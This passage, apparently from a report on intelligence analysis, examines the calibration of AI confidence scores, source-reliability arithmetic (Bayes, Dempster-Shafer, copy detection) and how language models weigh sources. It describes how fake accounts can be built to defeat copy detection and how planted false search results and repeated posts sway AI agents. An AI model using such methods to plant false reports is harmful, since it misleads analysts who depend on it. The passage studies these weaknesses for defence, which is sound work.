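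A useless score can also have an ECE of zero. If the truck detector gave all 200 boxes a score of 0.74, the overall share correct, it would be perfectly calibrated but could not separate a real truck from a false alarm. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Many testers therefore use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A perfect Brier score is zero, and the constant score of 0.74 would not achieve it. But the Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it does not measure either one alone.

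### Recent language models

Developers of language models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public documentation for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. Scale AI, a data company, calculates a calibration error for its leaderboard on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but ranks the models by accuracy. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from outside researchers.

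*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the test closest to an intelligence analyst's work. Sánchez asked the flagship models of six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each, and required a confidence figure from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a figure of at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its figures averaged 98.5, but 83 per cent of the answers were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 matched its accuracy much more closely. Where it gave a figure of at least 90, its figures averaged 94.5 and 95 per cent of the answers were right.

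Sánchez then hid the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. Fable 5 became mildly overconfident: its answers in that range had an average confidence of 93.5 per cent, and 89 per cent were right. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at about 17 points. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of how a date or sum of money was formatted, which exaggerates the overconfidence. Confident mistakes remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

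Models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Guessing among the four options and stating 25 per cent confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. When a force replaces one model with another behind the same display, as the Pentagon did with Claude, "90 per cent sure" may correspond to a different chance of being right.

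Calibration also depends on how difficult the question is. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from an earlier generation, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. One task was to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. When a guess had to fall within one year of the true age, the models gave it a 34 per cent chance on average, but the real chance was below 10 per cent. When it had to fall within 20 years, they gave it about 80 per cent, and the real chance was 92 per cent. Stated confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the real chance did, so it was most inflated on the hardest questions. Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average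 ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. Analysts can't assume that a confidence score calibrated on routine documents will be reliable for an ambiguous intercept.

### Detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Developers usually test a detector on images much like those they trained it on, but war brings smoke, damaged cameras and new camouflage. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared detectors' calibration on ordinary and artificially corrupted driving data. On the ordinary data, the calibration error was 8.6 per cent for a camera-based detector and 15.5 per cent for one that used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. On the corrupted data, the errors rose to 13.0 and 22.5 per cent. After training, developers can adjust a detector's scores using a sample of cases whose answers they know. The best standard adjustment cut the camera detector's error to 3.0 per cent on the ordinary data,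 but only to 7.4 per cent on the corrupted data. That is much better than no adjustment, but more than twice the error developers would have expected from the ordinary data.

Calibration error can be much larger on degraded satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, noise and blur added. On clean pictures the average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the model, while average accuracy fell from 84 to 15 per cent. A person would notice that cloud covered the whole picture, but at the middle of the five cloud levels accuracy had already fallen to 34 per cent and all but one of the models had an ECE above 0.2. Nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence. These models classified whole pictures rather than drawing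 boxes around objects, so the figures may not apply to military detectors. *Beyond Accuracy* also examined 152 papers on image models of this type and found that none reported calibration.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a single fitted number, could not undo the damage from cloud. Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on clean pictures, as a developer would have to before bad weather arrived. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used across different settings, explains that recalibration is difficult without labelled examples from the new setting. An armed force may have very few of those in the first days of a war.

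The US Air Force had a similar problem some years ago. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test in which an experimental target-recognition program did well under perfect conditions and then failed after a subtle change. Its actual success rate was about 25 per cent.

### A social media post and an attaché's report

Suppose every score is perfectly calibrated, and an analyst has two items on whether a battalion has left its depot. One is a social media post in clear type. The software that extracts its claim gives it a score of 0.97, but the channel that posted it has been right 40 per cent of the time. The other is a report from a defence attaché, a military officer at an embassy, who has been right 95 per cent of the time. It arrived as a poor scan, so the software gives it only 0.70.

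A list sorted by score puts the post first, even though the scores estimate only whether the software has read the words correctly. The analyst also needs the source to be right, so a simple estimate is the score multiplied by the probability that the source is right.

| Item | Reading score | Source's record | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.388 |
| Attaché's report | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

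Multiplication reverses the order. It assumes that the quality of the scan is unrelated to whether the attaché is right, and it leaves out misread items that happen to be true. Counting those items would still leave the post behind, because the software misreads such a post only 3 per cent of the time. Even if every misreading produced a true claim, the post's total would be 0.418. The channel would have to be right about 69 per cent of the time for the post to match the attaché's report.

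Checking the machine's reading also helps one item much more than the other. If a colleague reads the scan and confirms the wording, the estimate for the attaché's claim rises from 0.665 to 0.95. The same check on the post raises its estimate only from 0.388 to 0.40. A filter that hides every item with a confidence score below 0.8 would therefore remove the attaché's claim, which a minute of reading could turn into strong evidence, and keep the post, which reading can hardly improve. Real track records are seldom this exact, and multiplication is only the simplest way to include them.

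### Would better calibration solve the problem?

Calibrating the reading scores better would not help the analyst in this example, because they are already perfectly calibrated. Of a hundred posts with a score of 0.97, the software reads 97 correctly, and about 39 of those contain true claims. The analyst needs a score calibrated to the truth of the claim, which would be about 0.4 for the post.

Engineers can build scores like that when they know the right answers. Derner's robot software chooses whether to carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Each instruction in the data had a known label, such as clear or unsafe, so Derner could fit the probabilities to the labels and weigh them against the penalty for each mistake. With the penalties Derner chose, a robot that is unsure whether an instruction is clear or unsafe acts only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds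 18/19, or about 95 per cent. The robot carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the test. A threshold like this makes sense only if the probability is calibrated.

To calibrate a confidence score for intelligence claims, somebody would have to record many claims and later establish independently whether each was true. Intelligence work seldom produces such data. Many claims remain unverified because the unit moves on or a strike destroys the building. Staff are also more likely to follow up claims they acted on than ones they ignored, so the checked claims are an unrepresentative sample. If staff check claims against the existing file, they calibrate the score to agreement with that file, including any outdated entries.

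The record of a single source is usually short as well. An attaché who has been right in 19 reports out of 20 has an observed accuracy of 95 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 75 per cent to nearly 100. Military exercises could supply more outcomes, since the organisers know what happened, but a correction based on an exercise may not work against a real enemy. Derner cites research in which recalibration fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

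Even plentiful outcome data would not be enough if the software ignored the source. Suppose staff have read every item correctly, and half the items come from the 40 per cent channel and half from the attaché. A score of 0.675 on every item would be perfectly calibrated across the whole set, but it would overrate every post from the channel and underrate every report from the attaché. Dai and colleagues discuss a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within each of several chosen groups. If the groups are the individual sources, the score has to be about 0.4 for the channel and 0.95 for the attaché. Software can meet that standard only if each item's record still identifies its source.

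## How should the reliability of a source enter the calculation?

A program that knows where each item came from can use what staff know about the source. In the attaché example, multiplying the reading score by the source's track record was enough to rank the attaché's report above the social media post. But multiplication ignores how likely the battalion was to leave in the first place, and it provides no way to add a second report. Bayes' rule and the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence can handle both problems. They represent ignorance differently, but both require intelligence staff to say how reliable each source is and which reports share an origin.

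### Bayes' rule with an unreliable source

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the battalion has left its depot, or odds of 1 to 9. An account then posts that it has left. If the account is three times as likely to post this when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance.

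The source's reliability determines the likelihood ratio. An account that knows the answer with probability r and otherwise tosses a coin will report a departure with probability r + (1 − r)/2 if the battalion has left, and (1 − r)/2 if it hasn't. With r at 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. With r at 0.9, the ratio is 19, and one post raises the estimate from 10 to 68 per cent. An account that announces a departure every morning has a ratio of 1, so its posts should not change the estimate, even though it will be right on the day the battalion leaves. A consistent liar has a ratio below 1, so its posts are evidence against whatever they claim, provided that staff know it is lying.

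To convert a source's track record into a likelihood ratio, staff also need to know how common the reported events are. If 40 per cent of a channel's claims prove true, but only 10 per cent of such claims would be true without the channel's word for them, its posts have a ratio of 6 and are useful evidence. If 40 per cent would be true anyway, the ratio is 1 and the channel adds nothing.

A report should also change an analyst's opinion of its source. Suppose r = 0.5 means that analysts can't tell whether a new account is well informed or just guessing. A guesser is more likely than an informed account to report something surprising, such as a departure. If the account reports one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a departure from 10 to 25 per cent but lowers the probability that the account is well informed from 50 to 17 per cent. If a satellite image then confirms the departure, the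 probability that the account is well informed rises to 67 per cent. A program that marks sources down without waiting for confirmation will penalise whoever is first to report a real change.

### Separating doubt from disbelief

Under Bayes' rule, any probability that doesn't go to "left" goes to "stayed". Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, instead divides a total belief of 1, called mass, among sets of possibilities. In the depot example, these are "left", "stayed" and "left or stayed". Mass on "left or stayed" means the evidence doesn't help decide between the two, so it can be labelled "unknown".

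Shafer's method for handling a doubtful source is called discounting. If α is the source's reliability, from 0 to 1, and m(A) is the mass that its report would give to claim A if the source were fully reliable, the discounted masses are:

m′(A) = α × m(A)

m′(unknown) = 1 − α × (1 − m(unknown))

The software read the channel's post with a score of 0.97, so if the source were fully reliable, "left" would get 0.97 and "unknown" would get 0.03. With α at 0.4, "left" gets 0.388 and "unknown" gets 0.612. The 0.388 is the same product as before, but the other 0.612 is no longer evidence that the battalion stayed. Support for the claim now ranges from a minimum of 0.388, called its belief, to a maximum of 1, called its plausibility. The plausibility is 1 because the post contains no evidence against a departure.

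Strictly, α is the probability that the source is reliable, not the share of its claims that prove true. A source that knows the answer 40 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise will be right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. Using the channel's 40 per cent record as its α is therefore an approximation. The notation can also cause errors, because Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, uses α for the discount rate, so reliability is 1 − α. An engineer who typed 0.4 into software that follows this convention would give the post a belief of 0.582.

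The theory adds further evidence using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses from two pieces of evidence pair by pair and gives each product to whatever the two sets have in common. It then discards the products of contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Military researchers use the rule too. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025), for example, sets it out as a way to combine information from different sources. When one of the inputs is an ordinary probability, the calculation gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Xu, Yang and Wang argue in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (2025) that Dempster's rule is a probabilistic method that extends Bayes' rule.

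Combining the discounted post with the analysts' earlier 10 per cent estimate gives a 15 per cent chance that the battalion has left. Another common conversion, which Denœux describes, splits the unknown mass equally among the possibilities. This gives 69 per cent, because an equal split assumes even odds of departure before the post is considered. A screen could therefore show 39, 15 or 69 per cent for the same post with the same reliability rating, and a user would need to know which calculation the designers chose.

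### What copies do to the arithmetic

Suppose three accounts now report the departure, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, so the odds go from 1:9 to 27:9 and the probability rises from 10 to 75 per cent. But if two of the accounts copied the first, a case of circular reporting, they would have posted the same words whether or not the battalion had left. Their posts have a ratio of 1 once the original is known, and the probability stays at the 25 per cent given by the first report alone. The three posts may look the same on the screen in both cases.

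Discounting alone doesn't solve this. When several reports support the same claim and none contradicts it, Dempster's rule multiplies their unknown masses. Three copies of the channel's post leave an unknown mass of 0.612 × 0.612 × 0.612, or about 0.23, so belief in the departure rises to 0.77, already higher than the 0.665 for the attaché's report. Seven copies raise it to 0.97, the post's reading score before discounting.

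The calculation goes wrong because it treats each copy as a new chance that the source is reliable, although all the copies come from one channel. Software that knows the copies share an origin can combine them first and discount the result once. The three copies then confirm beyond reasonable doubt what the channel wrote, but belief in the departure can't exceed the channel's reliability of 0.40, however often people repost the message. This is probably the easiest remedy, but it works only if the system has recorded the original source.

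Dempster's rule assumes distinct evidence, as Denœux explains. People who share experiences don't provide it, even when they write separate reports in their own words, as two liaison officers might after attending the same briefing. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, counts dependence and source reliability among the frequently misunderstood aspects of combining beliefs. Users often can't check whether sources are independent or reliable.

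### Remedies when the origin is unknown

Denœux proposes a "cautious rule" for evidence that may overlap. It is idempotent, meaning that combining a report with itself changes nothing, so three copies of the post stay at 0.388. But the rule also ignores some real corroboration. If the channel and the attaché are independent, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.795 in the departure, while the cautious rule stays at the attaché's 0.665. The cautious rule also assumes that the sources are reliable, so software would still have to discount them first. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) seeks a framework for combining non-distinct sources that applies to every kind of belief function.

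Engineers who track ships and aircraft face the same problem with positions. Suppose two stations each report a ship's position with a typical error of 10 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the positions reduces the error to about 7 metres. If both stations are relaying one radar's measurement, it stays at 10. When the engineers don't know how the errors are related, they can use covariance intersection. For a single coordinate the formula is:

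1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the squared errors of the two estimates, P is the squared error of the combined estimate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If both inputs have an error of 10 metres, so does the result, whatever the weight. The method never overstates the precision of the result, as long as each station reports its own error accurately. It does not help if both stations relay a false position, and it applies to measurements rather than to claims such as "the battalion has left".

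A third approach is to detect when one source has copied another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, do this by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources will often agree on the truth but rarely on the same error. In their settings for a test on bookshops, an independent source is wrong 20 per cent of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 per cent of its entries. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is then 0.0004 if they are independent and 0.16 if one copies the other. One shared error therefore favours copying by about 400 to 1, while one shared correct answer favours it by only 1.2 to 1.

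The program can't identify shared mistakes without the true answers, and it can't find the true answers without working out who copied whom, so it estimates both in repeated rounds. In each round, it estimates the probability of copying between each pair of sources, reduces but does not remove the votes of likely copiers, and picks the winning answers. It uses those answers to start the next round and stops when the results settle. In one worked example, three sources agree, each pair has a 40 per cent chance of being connected, and copiers copy 80 per cent of the time, so the three count as about 2.1 votes. Three posts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would then raise the battalion's probability from 10 per cent to roughly 52, compared with 25 if the posts were copies and 75 if they were independent.

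Dong and colleagues tested this on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books, often incorrectly. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote got 71 per cent of the author lists right. Detecting copying between shops raised this to 83 per cent, and the best version, which also estimated each shop's accuracy and allowed for similar spellings, reached 89 per cent. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy, since a majority vote among only the ten shops that others appeared to copy most was right 58 per cent of the time.

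Copying is harder to detect in intelligence than in data about books. A battalion's position changes, unlike a book's authors, so two honest observers who rely on yesterday's position will make the same error without having copied each other. The program also needs many overlapping claims from each source, which new accounts don't have. Speed may be a problem as well. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that copy detection can slow the search for true values by a factor of 10 to 100, and presents a faster method.

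Deliberate deception can also defeat it. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 false accounts that copied all their answers from one another could not overturn a single true value. But six were enough when the copiers gave random answers half the time, which made them look independent, and four were enough when the account they copied was accurate about everything except the one lie. An intelligence service that wanted to plant a false report could prepare such accounts well in advance.

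### When agreement stands in for reliability

Many programs have no track record for their sources, so they estimate reliability from how often the sources agree. They take a vote, rate each source by how often it gave the winning answer, and vote again with more weight on the better-rated sources. This can work well if the sources make different errors. In the bookshop test, a version that estimated accuracy but ignored copying was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the simple vote.

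Rating sources by how often they agree with one another fails when a majority repeats an error. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one source is right about everyone, and two others have copied a fourth, including most of its mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. A program that then rates sources by agreement rates the copied source and one of its copiers highly, so their errors carry even more weight in the next round. A version that also looked for copying identified all five employers correctly and estimated the accuracy of the one correct source at 97 per cent. In simulations where 80 per cent of the sources were copiers, programs that rated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote.

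The same thing could happen with official records. If three offices held copies of one outdated database, a program that learns reliability from agreement among sources would lower its rating of an observer who noticed a change the database missed.

### When trusted sources contradict each other

Dempster's rule has a separate problem when sources conflict. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described it in a 1984 book review that set off a long debate, according to the dst R package's *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1 per cent chance. The other is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because the rule discards every combination in which the doctors disagree and a tumour is the only diagnosis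 both consider possible. Intelligence staff would get an equally strange result if two trusted agents placed a battalion in different towns and each allowed a 1 per cent chance that it was in a third.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would also yield the tumour if those figures were used as likelihoods. Even slight doubt about the doctors changes the result. If each is 99 per cent reliable, discounting before combination reduces the tumour to about 1.5 per cent and gives meningitis and concussion about 49 per cent each. Denœux likewise notes that the rule's problems often come from an incorrect or incomplete model. He also mentions a rule for cases where at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which. For the two doctors, it assigns 98 per cent to "meningitis or concussion". The dst R package's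 *Zadeh Example* reaches the same answer with Dempster's rule itself by including the doctors' possible unreliability in the model.

*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the rule can't manage conflict between sources and that the theory's foundations are contradictory. It argues instead for PCR5, a rule that returns the conflicting mass to the competing claims in proportion to their support. In Zadeh's example, PCR5 gives meningitis and concussion almost 50 per cent each.

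For intelligence work, the defenders have the stronger argument, because no agent or sensor deserves a reliability of exactly 1, and discounting removes the absurd result. But a sensible final number can still hide the conflict, since two undecided doctors could also produce 49 per cent for each diagnosis. Denœux mentions the proposal that a large conflict should lead to a search for its cause, as an analyst should do when a report is graded A5. Dempster's rule calculates how much of the evidence conflicts before it rescales the masses, so a fusion system could show that figure next to the result.

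### Putting numbers on the Admiralty code

All these calculations need a numerical value for reliability, but the official definitions of the Admiralty letter grades offer little support for any particular number. Icard reviews Bayesian, Dempster-Shafer and other numerical versions of the code. A NATO research paper sets B, "usually reliable", at 0.85, but the 2003 definition of a B, which Dragos reproduces, would fit 0.75 or 0.95 just as well.

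The value chosen for the source's α greatly affects the result. Suppose analysts put the chance that the battalion has left at 10 per cent, then a B source reports that it has, and the software reads the report perfectly. Discounting and Dempster's rule then give a 31 per cent chance of departure if α is 0.75, 43 per cent if it is 0.85, and 69 per cent if it is 0.95.

It also matters what the number describes:

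| Meaning of 0.85 | Chance that the battalion has left |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent of the source's comparable claims have proved true | 85% |
| The source is reliable with probability 0.85, and its report is otherwise uninformative | 43% |
| The source gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time, whether or not the battalion has left | 39% |

Asking experts for better numbers may not help. Icard describes an experiment in which officers gave probabilities for "probable" that ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, and for "improbable" from 0 to 0.70, although in another experiment 90 per cent agreed that "probably" meant 0.75. These words belong to the credibility scale, but there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement on "usually reliable". A fixed table of numbers would make the software consistent, but the officers who assigned the letters may still have meant different things by them.

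The grades may also contain less information than the scale allows. Icard cites a 1968 study of 695 ratings from US Army field exercises, in which 75 per cent were B2 and officers never used 21 of the 36 combinations. If a modern force grades the same way, the number it assigns to B will set the weight of most of its reports, and the software will have little basis for distinguishing between sources.

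A further problem for formulas that use both characters is that officers don't weigh them equally. In a 1975 experiment by Samet, also in Icard's review, credibility had about three times as much influence as reliability on the probabilities that 35 of 37 officers gave to combined grades. Icard therefore proposes a logic in which the credibility digit sets an initial rank for the message and the reliability letter adjusts it. This matches how officers already think, but only a comparison with later outcomes could show how well either character predicts the truth.

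Using the digit also risks double counting. Suppose the farmer's report gets a 1 because a satellite image confirms it. If a program converts the 1 into a high probability and then adds the image as evidence, it has used the image twice. Because the digit already reflects other evidence, a program that has that evidence should generally leave the digit out of the calculation. It can still use the letter, which describes the source, in a likelihood ratio or a discount.

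F is the hardest letter to convert. An α of zero would make the farmer's first report worthless, and an α of 0.5 would look as if somebody had measured the farmer's reliability and found it mediocre. Subjective logic, one of the approaches in Icard's review, keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty about a source separate. In its usual form, belief is the number of correct reports divided by the number of checked reports plus 2. Disbelief is the number of mistakes divided by the same total, and uncertainty is 2 divided by that total. An attaché with 19 correct reports and one mistake therefore gets a belief of 19/22 (about 0.86), a disbelief of 1/22 (0.05) and an uncertainty of 2/22 (0.09). A new source has only uncertainty, while a source that is always wrong accumulates disbelief, so F and E remain distinct.

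That method is much better justified because it takes its numbers from counted outcomes instead of the wording of a grade. But a short record still leaves the estimate uncertain. For a source that has been right in 17 of 20 reports, or 0.85, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. Until better data exist, a force that wants numerical grades could run each calculation with a low and a high value and show both results. If both lead to the same decision, the exact value doesn't matter, and if they don't, an analyst has a reason to look for another source.

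### Recent research on learned reliability

Several recent fusion methods calculate reliability instead of using an officer's rating. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) addresses conflicting evidence and, as the title indicates, weights it by past experience. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (2025) compares each source's predictions with the correct answers in training data. A source that always gives the correct answer full probability has a "global reliability" of 1, and the value falls as its predictions get worse.

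However, before it discounts a report, this method multiplies the source's global reliability by the amount of information in the report and takes the square root. That can be a problem if the information value partly reflects how clearly the software could read the report. If the channel's global reliability is 0.40 and the attaché's is 0.95, the social media post would get a discount factor of 0.62 and a final belief of 0.60, while the attaché's badly scanned report would get 0.82 and 0.57. The post would rank first again, even though the formula includes its source's reliability. The method was designed for a different situation, classification tasks with labelled examples, but this calculation shows why a force would need to test such a formula on its own kinds of reports.

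*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) describes a network that learns to calculate a separate α for each source every time it receives new data. It uses that source's evidence, the average across all sources, and the difference between the two. This is useful for sensors whose quality changes from hour to hour, such as a camera in fog, because a fixed letter grade can't reflect those changes. But repeated reports can distort the average. If four of five inputs repeat one false report, the average will be close to that report, and the accurate source will differ most from the average. Whether the network then discounts the accurate source depends on whether its training data contained similar cases.

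The network also leaves its first source undiscounted, with an α of exactly 1, as a reference for the others. Designers of a military version would have to decide which stream to use as the reference. A database of verified records would be a natural choice, but any outdated entry would then enter the calculation at full weight.

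## Do language models take account of who said something?

Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule can both account for a source's reliability in the calculation, but a language model has no setting for it. If an analyst asks an assistant whether the battalion has left its depot, the model receives the reports as text. The weight it gives the attaché over an anonymous channel depends on its training and on how the designers present the reports. Researchers measure that weight by giving models conflicting documents and changing who the documents appear to come from. They have found large differences between models and several ways that a less reliable source can determine a model's answer.

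### Retrieval selects for relevance

Assistants that answer questions about a collection of documents generally use retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a retriever finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them, often with citations (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the question the same way, scores each passage by its closeness to the question, and copies the few highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages and what it learned in training.

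The similarity score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage. A post that reads "the battalion has left the depot" nearly repeats the analyst's question, so it may well outscore a dispatch from the attaché that mentions empty vehicle sheds in its fourth paragraph. If the system sends five passages to the model and the channel has posted its claim in five versions, the dispatch may be left out.

Designers can include the source's reliability in the ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each similarity score by a reliability value for the type of source. This could move the dispatch above the post, just as multiplying the reading scores by the sources' track records did. But the test of this method used false documents whose source type marked them as less credible. A false article on a site that the system classifies as a newspaper would still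 get a newspaper's reliability value.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment on how models use text after it is retrieved. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. The Llama 2 test used 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They showed a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which one its answer followed, then edited paragraphs to see what changed the result. The model's answer followed a paragraph substantially more often if the paragraph opened with a line saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made little difference, or made the answer follow the paragraph less often.

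Relevance can therefore help a document twice, once in retrieval and again in the answer. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the experiment did not test whether the publisher matters. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and an early Claude, are also several generations old.

### Publishers and names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the source of a claim affects a model's answer. They wrote pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, using fictional people, buildings and events so that the models could not already know the answers. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Across 13 open models, government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media accounts behind them. Every model also favoured a table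 with a source over one without, even when the source was an unknown social media account.

This ranking applies to categories of sources, whereas an Admiralty letter applies to an individual source. If the ranking carried over to war reporting, the enemy defence ministry's denial that trucks had left would outweigh the account of a farmer who saw them leave.

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events and asked them to choose one. The three articles came from real outlets, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked.

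Some preferences were sensible. In a separate test on reading lists, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for medical papers but 19 per cent of the time for papers on computer vision. Models also tended to treat similar-looking names for one outlet alike, which Khan and colleagues think impostors could exploit. When the names were less similar, models could treat the same outlet differently. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its usual name and 53 per cent under its handle on X.

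Language models can also choose worse content because it comes from a source they favour. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers examined pairs of results where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model picked only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model picked the worse one a median of 68 per cent of the time. When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2 per cent. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preference.

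Shopping is very different from intelligence work, but the mistake resembles that of an evaluator who gives a report a 2 because it came from an A source. Song and colleagues also showed that training can cause this mistake. Models learned to favour a site itself when they were trained on examples in which that site usually had the better item.

### Track records and reliability labels

A source's name is at best a stand-in for its reliability. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether 13 models use a source's track record. In each scenario, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where something is or who has custody of it, and the text says how often each observer's earlier reports proved right. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate session, which claim it would support. They then swapped the two records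 and changed nothing else. A model that always follows the better record would switch sides every time and score 100 points.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
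| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify which observer had been right more often, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use that information. Swapping the observers' records shifted the answers of Qwen3.5-27B, an older model in the same family, by less than one point, while reordering the reports shifted them by 44 points. Testers who only ask a model which source is more reliable will miss this problem.

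The last column measures how much a model's choice depended on whether reports had separate origins. GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on this and hardly at all on sources' track records, while the reverse was true of GPT-6 Sol. Relying on only one of these is unsafe, because a sound estimate must account for both the sources' records and the independence of their reports.

A model would receive an Admiralty grade as a label on a report. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such labels in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let models search the web to answer factual questions, but rewrote the results to contain a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Fourteen models repeated the false answer 68 per cent of the time on average. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated it 56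 per cent of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false answers.

Yang and colleagues then labelled the false results for six of the models and told them to consider the labels.

| Label on the false result | Share of false answers adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |
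| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

A reliability of 0.10 should make an answer close to worthless, yet it lowered adoption by only four points. The test was harder than ordinary fusion in one respect, because the rewritten results offered no better-sourced report to prefer. A model could resist only by relying on its memory or expressing doubt. A label might matter more when a source graded A and one graded F disagree. Still, a force can't assume that a model will discount a report just because the grade is in the prompt.

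*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes related research that distinguishes between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. Qwen3.8-27B is a clear case of the second failure. The same research identifies giving each source a single rating as a limitation, because credibility depends on the claim. For example, an attaché may be excellent on troop movements but poor on cabinet politics.

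### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repetition can make models favor a weak source. They gave the models a table from a government agency and a conflicting table from social media. When the social media table appeared twice, under two different account names, all 13 models switched to its answer, and preference shifted toward it by 34 points on average. When it appeared twice under the same name, preference shifted by 30 points, although the repeat added no new source. When it appeared once, credited to both accounts, preference shifted by only 6 points and the models still favored the government table's answer.

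The models responded mostly to seeing the text again and very little to the number of witnesses. They should have done nearly the opposite, because a copied report adds little evidence when no new witness is behind it.

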